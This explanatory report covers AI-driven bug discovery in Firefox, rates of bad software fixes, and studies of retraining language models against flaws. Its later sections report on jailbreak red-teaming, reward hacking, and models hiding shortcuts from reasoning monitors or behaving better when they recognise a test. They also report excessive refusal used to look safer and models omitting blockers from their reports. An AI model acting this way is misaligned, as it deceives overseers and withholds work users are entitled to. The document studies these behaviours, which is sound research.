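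In early 2026, a scan of nearly 6,000 source files with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* says that 22 of them were security bugs, including 14 of high severity. Mozilla then built its own search system, in which AI models look for a bug in a given file and write a test that triggers it. With a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the system found 271 more security bugs, and Mozilla fixed all of them in a single release.

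Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, gives the sources of the 423 security bugs the company fixed in April. It says the remaining 111 divided roughly into thirds, which gives the three figures of about 37.

| How people found the bug | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
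| The same system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

A growth model fitted to Firefox's 2025 record would have forecast another 20 to 30 security bugs for April, but Mozilla fixed 14 to 21 times as many. The model would not have implied that Firefox was nearly free of security bugs, because it gives no finite total when the bug rate does not fall.

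The April figures suggest that the rate was steady in 2025 because the search was weak, not because Firefox contained few security bugs and testers were catching new ones soon after programmers introduced them. Mozilla's AI system accounted for about 345 of the fixes, while the company's fuzzers and other internal techniques accounted for about 37. Anyone who saw only the older techniques' results would not have known that the browser contained hundreds of other bugs.

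The stronger search involved more effort as well as better tools. Mozilla ran the AI system on many machines at once, and over 100 people contributed code to the work. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the bugs it had seen. The old search had a low but nonzero detection probability for these bugs.

Mozilla published details of twelve of the 271 bugs, in a selection it calls somewhat arbitrary, and gave ages for two of them, 15 and 20 years. Another involved tables with more than 65,535 rows, and fuzzers had missed it for years. These examples show that bugs can survive a very long time in a heavily tested program, but not how old the 271 typically were.

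Mozilla said that it had rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Before Mozilla gave these figures, SecurityWeek had suggested that many of the bugs were probably of lower severity, because the official advisory credited Claude with only three. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. It does not mean that an attacker could take over the browser, because that usually requires several bugs in combination, and Mozilla generally rates bugs by the type of crash without building an attack.

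A bug can be severe and still almost never cause a failure in ordinary use. Few people open a table with more than 65,535 rows by accident, so a low estimated failure rate could have been correct for ordinary users. An attacker, however, chooses the input that triggers the bug. Estimates based on ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to the risk from someone searching for a weakness, and the same would be true of the risk from users who try to provoke misbehaviour from an AI model.

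### What later searches found

In May, Mozilla said that it had not yet found all the bugs in Firefox. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model had found another 81 bugs that Mozilla rated high severity. Some of these may have been in code written since April, so it is unclear how many the earlier search missed.

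The new model also showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously thought. In tests on Linux, it built working attacks for 948 known vulnerabilities, while an earlier OpenAI model with the same research tools built 166. An estimate of how much harm the remaining defects could do therefore also depends on the skill of whoever examined the known ones.

It is hard to tell from public figures whether Firefox is running out of bugs to find. A release in late September fixed 76 vulnerabilities, according to Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026). About a month later, Firefox 159 fixed 167, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). But Mozilla has been releasing new versions more often since September, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security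 & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026). It has also started to publish a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them. A curve fitted to advisories per release would reflect these changes as well as any change in the number of bugs.

Mozilla has better evidence about one kind of attack. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's sandbox by altering prototypes, shared templates from which the program builds its objects. Mozilla made these templates unchangeable by default instead of repairing each case. Its engineers found many attempts at this kind of escape in the logs of the AI search, and the new design had blocked them all. These failed attempts are more informative than years without a report from a fuzzer, because the same search was finding serious bugs elsewhere in the browser.

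## How often software fixes introduce new defects

Programmers often make bad fixes, which leave part of the defect in place or introduce a new one. Most of the estimates so far assume instead that each repair removes one defect and adds none. Published rates of bad fixes by human programmers range from a few percent to more than a third, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted.

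Even a low rate matters when a company fixes many bugs at once. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. If 7% of those fixes each added a defect, Mozilla introduced about 30 that month, though not all of them would affect security.

### Missed inputs and broken features

Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010), in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, judge a fix by its coverage and its disruption. Coverage is the extent to which the fix handles the inputs that triggered the bug. Disruption is the set of other inputs on which the repaired program behaves wrongly.

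One example comes from Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript code. Rhino lacked a feature for handling calls to undefined methods. The first fix left out one mode of operation, and the programmer admitted in a code comment to having no idea what to do in that mode. The next fix covered the missing mode but broke something else. A third fix solved the problem three months after the work began, although the final change was under 100 lines long.

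To find out how common this is, Gu and colleagues looked for reopened bugs in the records of three projects and read the comments to see whether a bad fix was the reason. The last column of the table is the product of their figures.

| Project | Bugs | Reopened | Reopened because of a bad fix | Bad fixes as a share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,200 | 377 | 66% | 4.8% |
| AspectJ | 2,162 | 86 | 73% | 2.9% |
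| Rhino | 847 | 38 | 80% | 3.6% |

The paper's summary gives a higher figure, "as much as 9%", and attributes it to these three projects. That figure is actually based on all 31,201 bugs in the Apache database, and it includes 1,977 bad fixes plus 830 duplicate reports of them. Without the duplicates, the share is 6.3%. Gu and colleagues say all their figures are too low by an unknown amount, because programmers don't always reopen a bug after a bad fix.

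### Operating systems

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) reported higher rates in a sample of fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, the figure was 39%. Programmers who had never worked on the files involved made 27% of the incorrect fixes. According to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, almost half of the mistakes were serious enough to cause crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

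Fixing a defect can introduce another, and fixing that one can introduce a third. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced 1,579 regressions, which are bugs that break a working feature. Of the 1,542 code changes that fixed these bugs, 60 (3.9%) also introduced another regression. In one sequence that lasted 290 days, a fix for a crash in the graphics code stopped the system from detecting the memory size on an older chip, and the fix for that introduced a further error.

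Wu, Lin and colleagues found 3,706 Linux patches from 2012 to 2022 that fixed an earlier change and later needed fixing themselves (*Mitigating Security Risks in Linux with KLAUS*, 2023). The longest chains contained six changes, and one of them lasted 1,115 days. Elsewhere, Wu estimates that about 6% of Linux kernel patches are incorrect.

The new defect can be worse than the old one. In one case, Linux code for a short-range radio device failed to release some memory. A patch corrected that but allowed the system to release the same memory twice, which attackers can exploit more easily. Rerunning the original test could not reveal the new flaw, because it appeared only when a second connection used the device. The flaw stayed in Linux for almost two months.

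Security fixes can also remain wrong for much longer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 26 faulty Linux fixes in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*. Eleven left some of the original defects in place, and the other 15 repaired the defect wrongly or introduced a new one. Most were discovered after 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days. In that case the programmer had cleared one variable twice and had not cleared the adjacent one, so the system leaked data.

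Liu and colleagues found their cases by searching vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so their 26 cases do not show how often fixes are incomplete or incorrect. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that put incomplete fixes at 12% of all security fixes. Because of the long delays, any rate measured soon after the fixes will be too low.

### What the 7% figure rests on

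Capers Jones, a software consultant, has long said that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes Jones as adding that the rate has exceeded 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. Jones's *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* gives 7% as the US average.

The evidence that 7% of repairs introduce new defects is thin. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011) assumes this rate in a worked example, and assumes 3.5% for a better-run project. The article says that its table of defect averages comes from more than 13,000 projects, but it doesn't say how many repairs were examined or how to decide which ones added a defect. According to DevelopSense, Jones listed the sources of such data in a 2002 presentation as about 600 client companies, some government and military groups, and observations from lawsuits.

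DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* quotes one of Jones's own books, which calls this kind of data "clearly biased" because very few companies track defects precisely enough. It also reports that the same table of averages appeared unchanged in presentations from 2000 to 2013. The 7% is therefore best treated as an experienced consultant's estimate.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

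The studies differ in what they count as a bad fix and in what they divide by.

| Source | Counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Bad fixes behind reopened bugs, and their duplicates | All reported bugs | 9% |
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes that affected users | Sampled fixes for bugs found after release | 14.8–24.4% |
| Jones | Repairs that add a defect | All repairs | about 7% |
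| Xiao and colleagues | Fixes that cause another known regression | Changes that fix regressions | 3.9% |
| Wu | Incorrect patches | Linux kernel patches | about 6% |

Suppose programmers make 1,000 fixes, of which 60 add a defect and another 100 leave part of the old one in place. The rate is 6% by Jones's definition, but 16% if every incorrect fix counts. A researcher who relied on reopened bugs and found only half of the incorrect fixes would report 8%. The same fixes can produce all three rates, so the table doesn't show whether Linux programmers are better or worse at fixing bugs than Apache programmers.

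### Fixes that passed the test

Field studies miss bad fixes that nobody has noticed. To avoid this, Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, reviewed every fix in an experiment. They gave eleven professional software engineers and one researcher 27 real bugs from find and grep, two widely used programs for searching files. For each bug, participants received a short report, the source code and a test that failed because of the bug.

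The developers submitted 290 patches, and 282 of them passed the test. Two of the researchers then reviewed the code and judged only 182 patches correct, or 63% of those submitted, so more than a third of the patches that passed were wrong. *How Developers Debug Software*, an earlier poster by the same team, reported 170 correct patches out of 291.

| Problem with the patch | Patches |
|---|---|
| Broke something that had worked | 60 |
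| Fixed the bug for only some inputs | 22 |
| Hid the symptom and left the cause | 19 |
| Changed something it should have left alone | 7 |

One bug in `find` affected searches by file age. A search for files less than two days old returned files exactly two days old instead, and searches for older files had the same fault. One incorrect patch fixed the search for newer files but not the search for older ones. The patch passed the supplied test, which checked only the search for newer files.

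The participants usually understood the bugs. On average, ten of the twelve gave essentially the same diagnosis, so many of the mistakes must have come from the repair itself. They worked on unfamiliar code, with about 45 minutes suggested for each bug and no colleague to check the patch. The 37% error rate is therefore a rate for first attempts, and a company that reviews its fixes should release fewer bad ones. The rate does show that passing the test that exposed a bug is weak evidence that a fix is correct.

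### Fixes written by AI

Language models have made similar mistakes when fixing security flaws. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested 319 model-written patches for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. Only 24.8% removed the vulnerability and passed the program's ordinary tests, 51.4% did neither, and the remaining 24% or so did one but not the other. The most common failure was valid code based on a misunderstanding of the problem.

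A separate study, summarised in noze's *Model-generated patches*, had close to the same result. On average, 26.0% of the patches fixed the flaw without changing the program's behaviour, 20.1% fixed it but changed the behaviour, and 53.9% failed to fix it, added a new vulnerability or both. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile from a security point of view.

Coding models improve quickly, so current ones probably do better than these percentages. But Al-Maamari measures success by passing tests, and in the experiment with find and grep, many patches that passed were still wrong. These studies are also weak evidence of how many bad fixes reach users, because developers can reject a patch that fails its tests.

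### The cost of imperfect repair

Suppose a program starts with N defects and each fix adds r new ones on average. Fixing the original defects creates rN more, fixing those creates r²N, and so on. If testers eventually find everything, the expected number of fixes is

N + rN + r²N + … = N/(1 − r).

| New defects per fix (r) | Fixes needed for 100 original defects |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 108 |
| 0.2 | 125 |
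| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 1 or more | no finite number |

If every fix adds exactly one defect, the work never ends. If fixes add one defect only on average (r = 1), a chance run of fixes that add none will eventually end the work, but the expected number of fixes is still infinite.

The same formula can cover fixes that leave the old defect in place. If a fix fails to remove its defect with probability q, it leaves q + r defects to fix on average, and the total becomes N/(1 − q − r). In the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, 60 of the 290 patches broke something and 48 had other faults. If each of these 108 patches left one defect to fix, 100 bugs would need about 159 attempts. With Yin and colleagues' rates, the same calculation gives 117 to 132 attempts.

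At rates like these, bad fixes add moderately to the work but can greatly increase the number of defects left at the end. Suppose testers find 95 of a program's 100 defects and programmers fix them all. At r = 0.07, the fixes add between six and seven defects, more than the five that testers missed. An estimate of five remaining defects, even if it was right before the repairs, is then less than half the true number. This applies to capture-recapture in particular, because it estimates the defects in the version that reviewers read, before programmers change it.

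When testing goes through several stages, each stage leaves a share 1 − e(1 − r) of the defects it started with, where e is the share that testers find and r is the number of new defects introduced per repair. Jones's worked example starts with 5,000 defects and has four stages, which find 38%, 40%, 35% and 42% of the defects present. With r = 0.07, this leaves about 835 defects. Jones gives 613, because the table subtracts the new defects in three of the stages, instead of adding them, and ignores them in the other. That is fewer than the roughly 701 that would remain if repairs introduced no new defects, so the table makes bad fixes appear to reduce the number of defects.

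New defects may also be harder to find than old ones. By Jones's averages, before release developers catch 70% of the defects that bad fixes introduce, compared with 85% of defects overall. Bad fixes would then account for 8% of all defects but 16% of those that reach customers. These averages have the weaknesses already described, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. The code containing a new defect has been tested less than the rest of the program, and the existing tests were designed before the defect existed.

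### When a fix makes a program less reliable

If a defect causes failures at rate λ and a new one would cause them at an average rate μ, a fix changes the program's expected failure rate by

rμ − λ.

A fix improves reliability on average only if λ, the failure rate of the defect it removes, is greater than rμ, where r is the average number of new defects per fix and μ is the average failure rate of a new defect. At r = 0.07, removing a defect that causes failures less than 7% as often as the average new one makes the program less reliable on average.

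In Adams's data on IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. If fixing one of these faults had a 7% chance of adding a defect that caused a failure once a century, the fix would raise the expected failure rate from that part of the program from 0.0002 to 0.0007 failures a year. A company might reasonably leave such a fault alone unless the failure would be very serious or an attacker could trigger it.

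### Imperfect repair in growth models

Goel and Okumoto extended the Jelinski-Moranda model to allow for fixes that fail. If each fix succeeds with probability p, the failure rate before the i-th failure, in the notation Tian uses, is

φ(N − p(i − 1)).

This equals pφ(N/p − (i − 1)), which is the original Jelinski-Moranda formula with N/p defects that each cause failures at rate pφ. For example, one program might have 80 defects and fixes that work 80% of the time, while another has 100 defects that each cause failures 80% as often and fixes that always work. Both produce the same pattern of failures, so no amount of failure data can distinguish them.

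The smooth Goel-Okumoto curve has the same property. Suppose testers find each remaining defect at rate b and every fix removes one defect and adds r. The number of defects present then shrinks at the rate b(1 − r), and the expected number found by time t is

m(t) = [N/(1 − r)](1 − e^(−b(1 − r)t)).

This is an ordinary Goel-Okumoto curve whose ceiling is N/(1 − r), the total number of fixes, instead of N. In the earlier example, testers found 40 defects in the first period and 24 in the second, which gave a fitted ceiling of 100. Every row below is consistent with those counts.

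| New defects per fix (r) | Defects at the start | Defects present after 64 fixes | Fixes still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.07 | 93 | 33 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 29 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 18 | 36 |

If new defects are as easy to find as old ones, the model still forecasts the remaining work correctly, though it slightly overestimates the number of defects now in the program. But new defects that the tests cannot trigger do not affect the curve. If one fix in ten added such a defect, the program would contain about six more defects after 64 fixes, and the record would be the same as in the first row.

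Tian notes that reliability still grows in practice as long as programmers introduce defects more slowly than they remove them. In this model, the expected failure rate stops falling when r reaches 1 and rises when r is above 1. A short record may not show this clearly, because a curve implying steady improvement also fitted data from Miller's simulation of a process that never improved.

### New defects and old hidden ones

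A failure that appears after a fix may come from an old defect. The fix may have removed a crash that had prevented users from reaching that defect, as in the earlier file import example. This looks the same as a bad fix in the failure record, because in both cases one failure disappears and another takes its place.

Sometimes a defect results from both the fix and the old code. In 2026, Linux developers patched a vulnerability called Dirty Frag, and about a week later another one, Fragnesia, came to light. According to Antiy's *Fragment Amnesia*, the patch had made a previously dormant flaw exploitable. Analysts might disagree about whether to count this as a defect the patch introduced or an old one it activated.

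Gu and colleagues' formal definition of disruption includes every input outside the original bug on which the repaired program gives a wrong result, so it does not separate new failures from those an unrelated defect already caused. A complete account of a program's correct behaviour is rarely available, so their tool uses the previous version and an existing set of tests instead.

Programmers can often tell whether a fix caused a failure by running the previous version on the input that now fails. If that version gives the right result, the fix is probably to blame, but if it crashes before reaching the relevant code, the test is inconclusive. Programmers can also search the project's history for the change that last touched the faulty lines, as Xiao and colleagues did for some of their Linux bugs. This search can identify the wrong change, and it does not work when the eventual fix only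 adds lines.

Any forecast of the remaining work should distinguish old hidden defects from those introduced by fixes. The number of old defects is limited, so each one found leaves fewer for later rounds. Bad fixes add new defects, so a team that mistakes these for old ones will expect the work to end sooner than it does. The two are harder to tell apart in AI models, because retraining can have side effects far from the flaw it targets and leaves no list of changed lines to inspect.

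## What happens when language models are trained against a detected flaw

Because retraining leaves no list of changed lines, researchers judge a fix by comparing the model's behaviour before and after. In some experiments, the flaw shrank even in situations the training did not cover. In others, the model kept misbehaving but mentioned it less often, or one kind of misbehaviour became rarer while another became more common.

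How much a comparison can show depends on what else changed. If researchers retrain a model and compare it with an untouched copy, a difference larger than chance would explain comes from the retraining. If a company compares its new release with the previous one, the difference could also come from new data, a different model size or other changes.

### Repeated rounds against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to help with a harmful request it would normally refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put four models through repeated rounds of attack and retraining.

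In each round, three automated tools attack the current model, and the successful attacks become training material. An AI research agent tries combinations of attack data and training methods in short runs, then trains the most promising ones in full. A new version replaces the old one only if it resists attacks better on a separate validation set. It must also follow instructions and answer harmless requests about as well as the original model. When no candidate meets these conditions, the process stops.

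The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded before the first round and after the last. The familiar attacks come from WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests, though the test used different ones. Training did not include the unseen attack, X-Teaming, which uses several AI agents that adapt their approach over a long conversation.

| Model | Rounds accepted | Familiar, before | Familiar, after | Unseen, before | Unseen, after |
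|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 11.05% | 0.45% | 80.50% | 16.98% |
| Ministral | 2 | 85.15% | 2.60% | 100.00% | 27.67% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 35.15% | 0.70% | 98.74% | 37.74% |
| Safin | 1 | 2.10% | 0.35% | 64.78% | 43.40% |
| Average | 2 | 33.36% | 1.03% | 86.01% | 31.45% |

The training also helped against attacks it did not cover. A second unseen method, which interferes with the model's reasoning about safety, succeeded on 72% to 100% of requests before the training and 0% to 18% afterwards. X-Teaming also succeeded less often on the retrained models than on four leading models that had not gone through the process, where its success rate was 57% to 85%.

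But a developer who retested only with familiar attacks would have measured an average success rate about one-thirtieth of the rate for X-Teaming, the unseen attack. The ranking would also have been wrong. Safin ended with the lowest rate on familiar attacks and the highest on X-Teaming, while Ministral had the highest rate on familiar attacks and the second lowest on X-Teaming.

The same fix can also work on one model and fail on another. Zheng and colleagues compared their process with MAGIC, an existing method that trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. On Qwen, MAGIC cut X-Teaming's success rate to 16.98%, the same as their own process did, but on DeepSeek it cut the rate only from 98.74% to 97.48%. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction will work just because it worked on an earlier model.

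The side effects were mostly small. All four models scored 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points lower on following instructions. The share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that the models answered fell by 2.8 points for both Ministral and Safin, and rose for Qwen and DeepSeek. The largest loss was a five-point drop in Ministral's score on graduate-level science questions. The conditions for accepting a new version did not include a science test, so the process could not have prevented this drop. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

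### Why the rounds stopped at 31%

For all four models, the process ended because no candidate in the next round met the conditions. The models had stopped changing, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 43% of requests.

The stopping rule helps explain this. A candidate could replace the current model only if it did better on a validation set drawn from the same collection as the training requests. By the end, familiar attacks rarely worked, so candidates had little room to improve on that set. A version that resisted X-Teaming much better but did no better on the validation set would have been rejected. The earlier model with twenty flaws looked nearly finished for the same reason.

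Zheng and colleagues give the X-Teaming success rate only at the start and the end, which is too few measurements to show that it is heading towards zero. If two rounds had each removed the same share of the successful attacks, the rate would have fallen by about 40% per round, and it would take another seven rounds to get from 31% to 1%. But the process had already failed to find another acceptable round.

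The 31% is also a failure rate, not a count of flaws. It might come from a single disposition to give in under persistent pressure or from many separate gaps. It applies to one attack method, and a stronger method could succeed more often, just as a stronger search of Firefox found bugs that years of testing had missed. Ordinary users rarely attack a model this way, so they would get harmful answers much less often.

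### Automated fixes for ten flaws

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered a wider range of flaws. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one flaw at a time in a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, checked the model's scores on three to five sets of tests for that flaw, and tried again. For most flaws, the agents tried between 150 and 220 methods.

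Chen and colleagues score a method by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closes, and they report scores for the best methods. They combine the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that leaves even one test unimproved scores zero.

| Flaw | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Makes statements it has reason to think false | 82% |
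| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
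| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of many noisy results. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one additional test for each flaw hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the original model on that test for all ten flaws. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the ones the agents had trained.

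As another check, an AI auditor talked to the models in new scenarios it had invented. The retrained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement sometimes differed greatly from the improvement in test scores. The auditor scored the models from 1 (safest) to 10, and the last column shows how far each model moved towards 1.

| Flaw | Gap closed on the agents' tests | Audit score before | Audit score after | Gap closed in the audit |
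|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.1 | 86% |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.7 | 28% |

The two fixes look almost equally good on the tests that guided them, but the deception fix left most of the problem in place when the auditor used its own scenarios. A method from the middle of the deception ranking got an audit score of 5.4, slightly better than the top-ranked method's. Searching beyond that method raised the test score without detectably improving the audit score.

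Fixes generalised much less when the agents had only one set of tests. In one trial, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the prompt-injection test it targeted. On two others, it closed the gap by 2.0% and widened it by 11.9%. Chen and colleagues repeated the trial for jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each working on a different test. Every team improved its score on its own test, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues had found the same problem when they trained a Claude model on scenarios close to the test.

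### Side effects of the fixes

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 points before the check would reliably detect the drop.

The best method lowered the instruction-following score for all ten flaws, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The comparisons share the same prompts and some of the same starting models, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation. The method that nearly eliminated reward hacking also lowered the model's mathematics score by ten points.

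Refusing more often is another easy way to look safer. In the jailbreak trial, Chen and colleagues required models to answer at least 58% of harmless requests. One method left a model answering 6%. Among methods aimed at one of the tests, those that failed this requirement closed an average of 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that met it.

Fixing one flaw might make another worse. To test this, the researchers had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. The best accepted versions improved on all ten, as did about a third of all attempts on the smaller model and over 60% of those on the larger one. The flaw that most often got worse in the smaller model was its willingness to help with harmful tasks, which increased in 135 of 340 attempts.

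This is good evidence that these ten problems do not simply replace one another, but it doesn't show what happened to problems that nobody measured. Excessive refusal again limited progress. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring attempt had more than twice the combined safety score of the best accepted one, but it was rejected because it refused too many harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten flaws, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The same audit was used to guide the work and to score the result, so the 65% measures success on those ten flaws, not general alignment.

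All these experiments began with a flaw the researchers could already measure. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a limit of the approach, because without a test the agents have nothing to improve. They also did not check whether the corrections survive further training on other tasks, as the corrections would have to if developers went through several rounds of fixes.

### Penalties on written reasoning

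Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use monitors to check it for misbehaviour. If training makes a model write less about its misbehaviour without making it behave better, these monitors become less useful.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning as well. The training run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis.

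*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage in which Google reports that language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some period at the start, and that the number rose in line with the signs of hacking.

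| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |

On these assumptions, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about 10%. Language about hacking fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote less about each one. A developer who tracked progress by searching the reasoning for such language would have recorded a large improvement while the misbehaviour was increasing.

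In a similar Google run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, since a model may discover more of them as training goes on. Google cites the case as an example of why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

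OpenAI had found a similar effect in a deliberate experiment in 2025. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises the study, in which a model sometimes ended a set of software tests early so that its work would appear to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions detected 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning detected 95%. When the researchers penalised another model for reasoning about such tricks, it still used them, though less often, and they no longer appeared in its reasoning.

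The penalty reduced the misbehaviour, unlike in Google's run, but whether that was worth making the monitor less effective depends on the size of the reduction. If the reasoning no longer helps, the share of tricks the monitor misses rises from 5% to 40%. The number of undetected tricks then falls only if the penalty eliminates more than seven eighths of all tricks. This calculation combines results from two different models, so it is only a rough guide.

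A model's reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer, even without a penalty. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint one time in four on average. OpenAI's confession training, described earlier, is one attempt to get a fuller account.

A penalty of this kind may reduce misbehaviour, but it also lowers the probability of detecting whatever misbehaviour is left. Either change would reduce the number of detections, so a falling count does not by itself show that fewer flaws remain. Such penalties are one way that repeated correction could leave behind mainly flaws that a model does not report.

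### Training against covert actions

A test score can also improve because the model recognises the test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the user needs. They taught the models written principles against such actions and trained them to reason about those principles before acting.

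The researchers then ran 26 tests that differed from the training. OpenAI's o3 model acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and in 0.4% after it. Taken at face value, the training eliminated about 97% of the covert actions.

However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research varied this awareness and found that the models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that recognizing the test explained part of the improvement.

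Test recognition would have to be very common to explain the whole drop from 13% to 0.4%. If the trained model never acted covertly in tests it recognised and still did so in 13% of the others, it would have to recognise about 97% of the tests. The training probably did change how the model behaves, but 0.4% may still underestimate how often it acts covertly in ordinary use. If it never did so in tests it recognised, its rate in the rest would be 0.8% if it recognised half the tests and 4% if it recognised 90%.

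Researchers can count how often a model mentions being in a test, but this gives only a minimum for how often it recognises one, since it may do so without saying so. Test recognition also makes scores less comparable between rounds of training, because if each round makes the model better at recognising tests, its scores will improve even if its behaviour in use stays the same.

### Differences between releases

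Most public evidence about commercial models comes from comparing one release with another. These comparisons help users learn how the new model behaves, but they seldom show which correction worked.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI credits improvements throughout training, from the choice of data to how it graded the model's answers, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

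eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's reasoning was also harder to monitor, which makes the number of flags harder to interpret. A monitor that catches 80% of 200 incidents raises 160 flags. It would raise 80 if the incidents fell to 100, or if they stayed at 200 and the monitor caught only 40% of them. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to examine a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

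Progress between versions has not been steady. Citing The New York Times, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model behaved deceptively and did not meet the company's safety standards. Cancelling an unsafe version is a good use of testing, but it also removes a bad result from the series of public releases. A curve fitted only to released models would therefore show smoother improvement than the developer saw.

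OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models in the next release took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception".

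An omission like this can do harm even when every action the model took was permitted. If a model cannot open one of five sales files and summarizes the other four without mentioning the missing one, readers will trust a total that is too low. Such omissions also make the model's self-reports less useful for detecting flaws.

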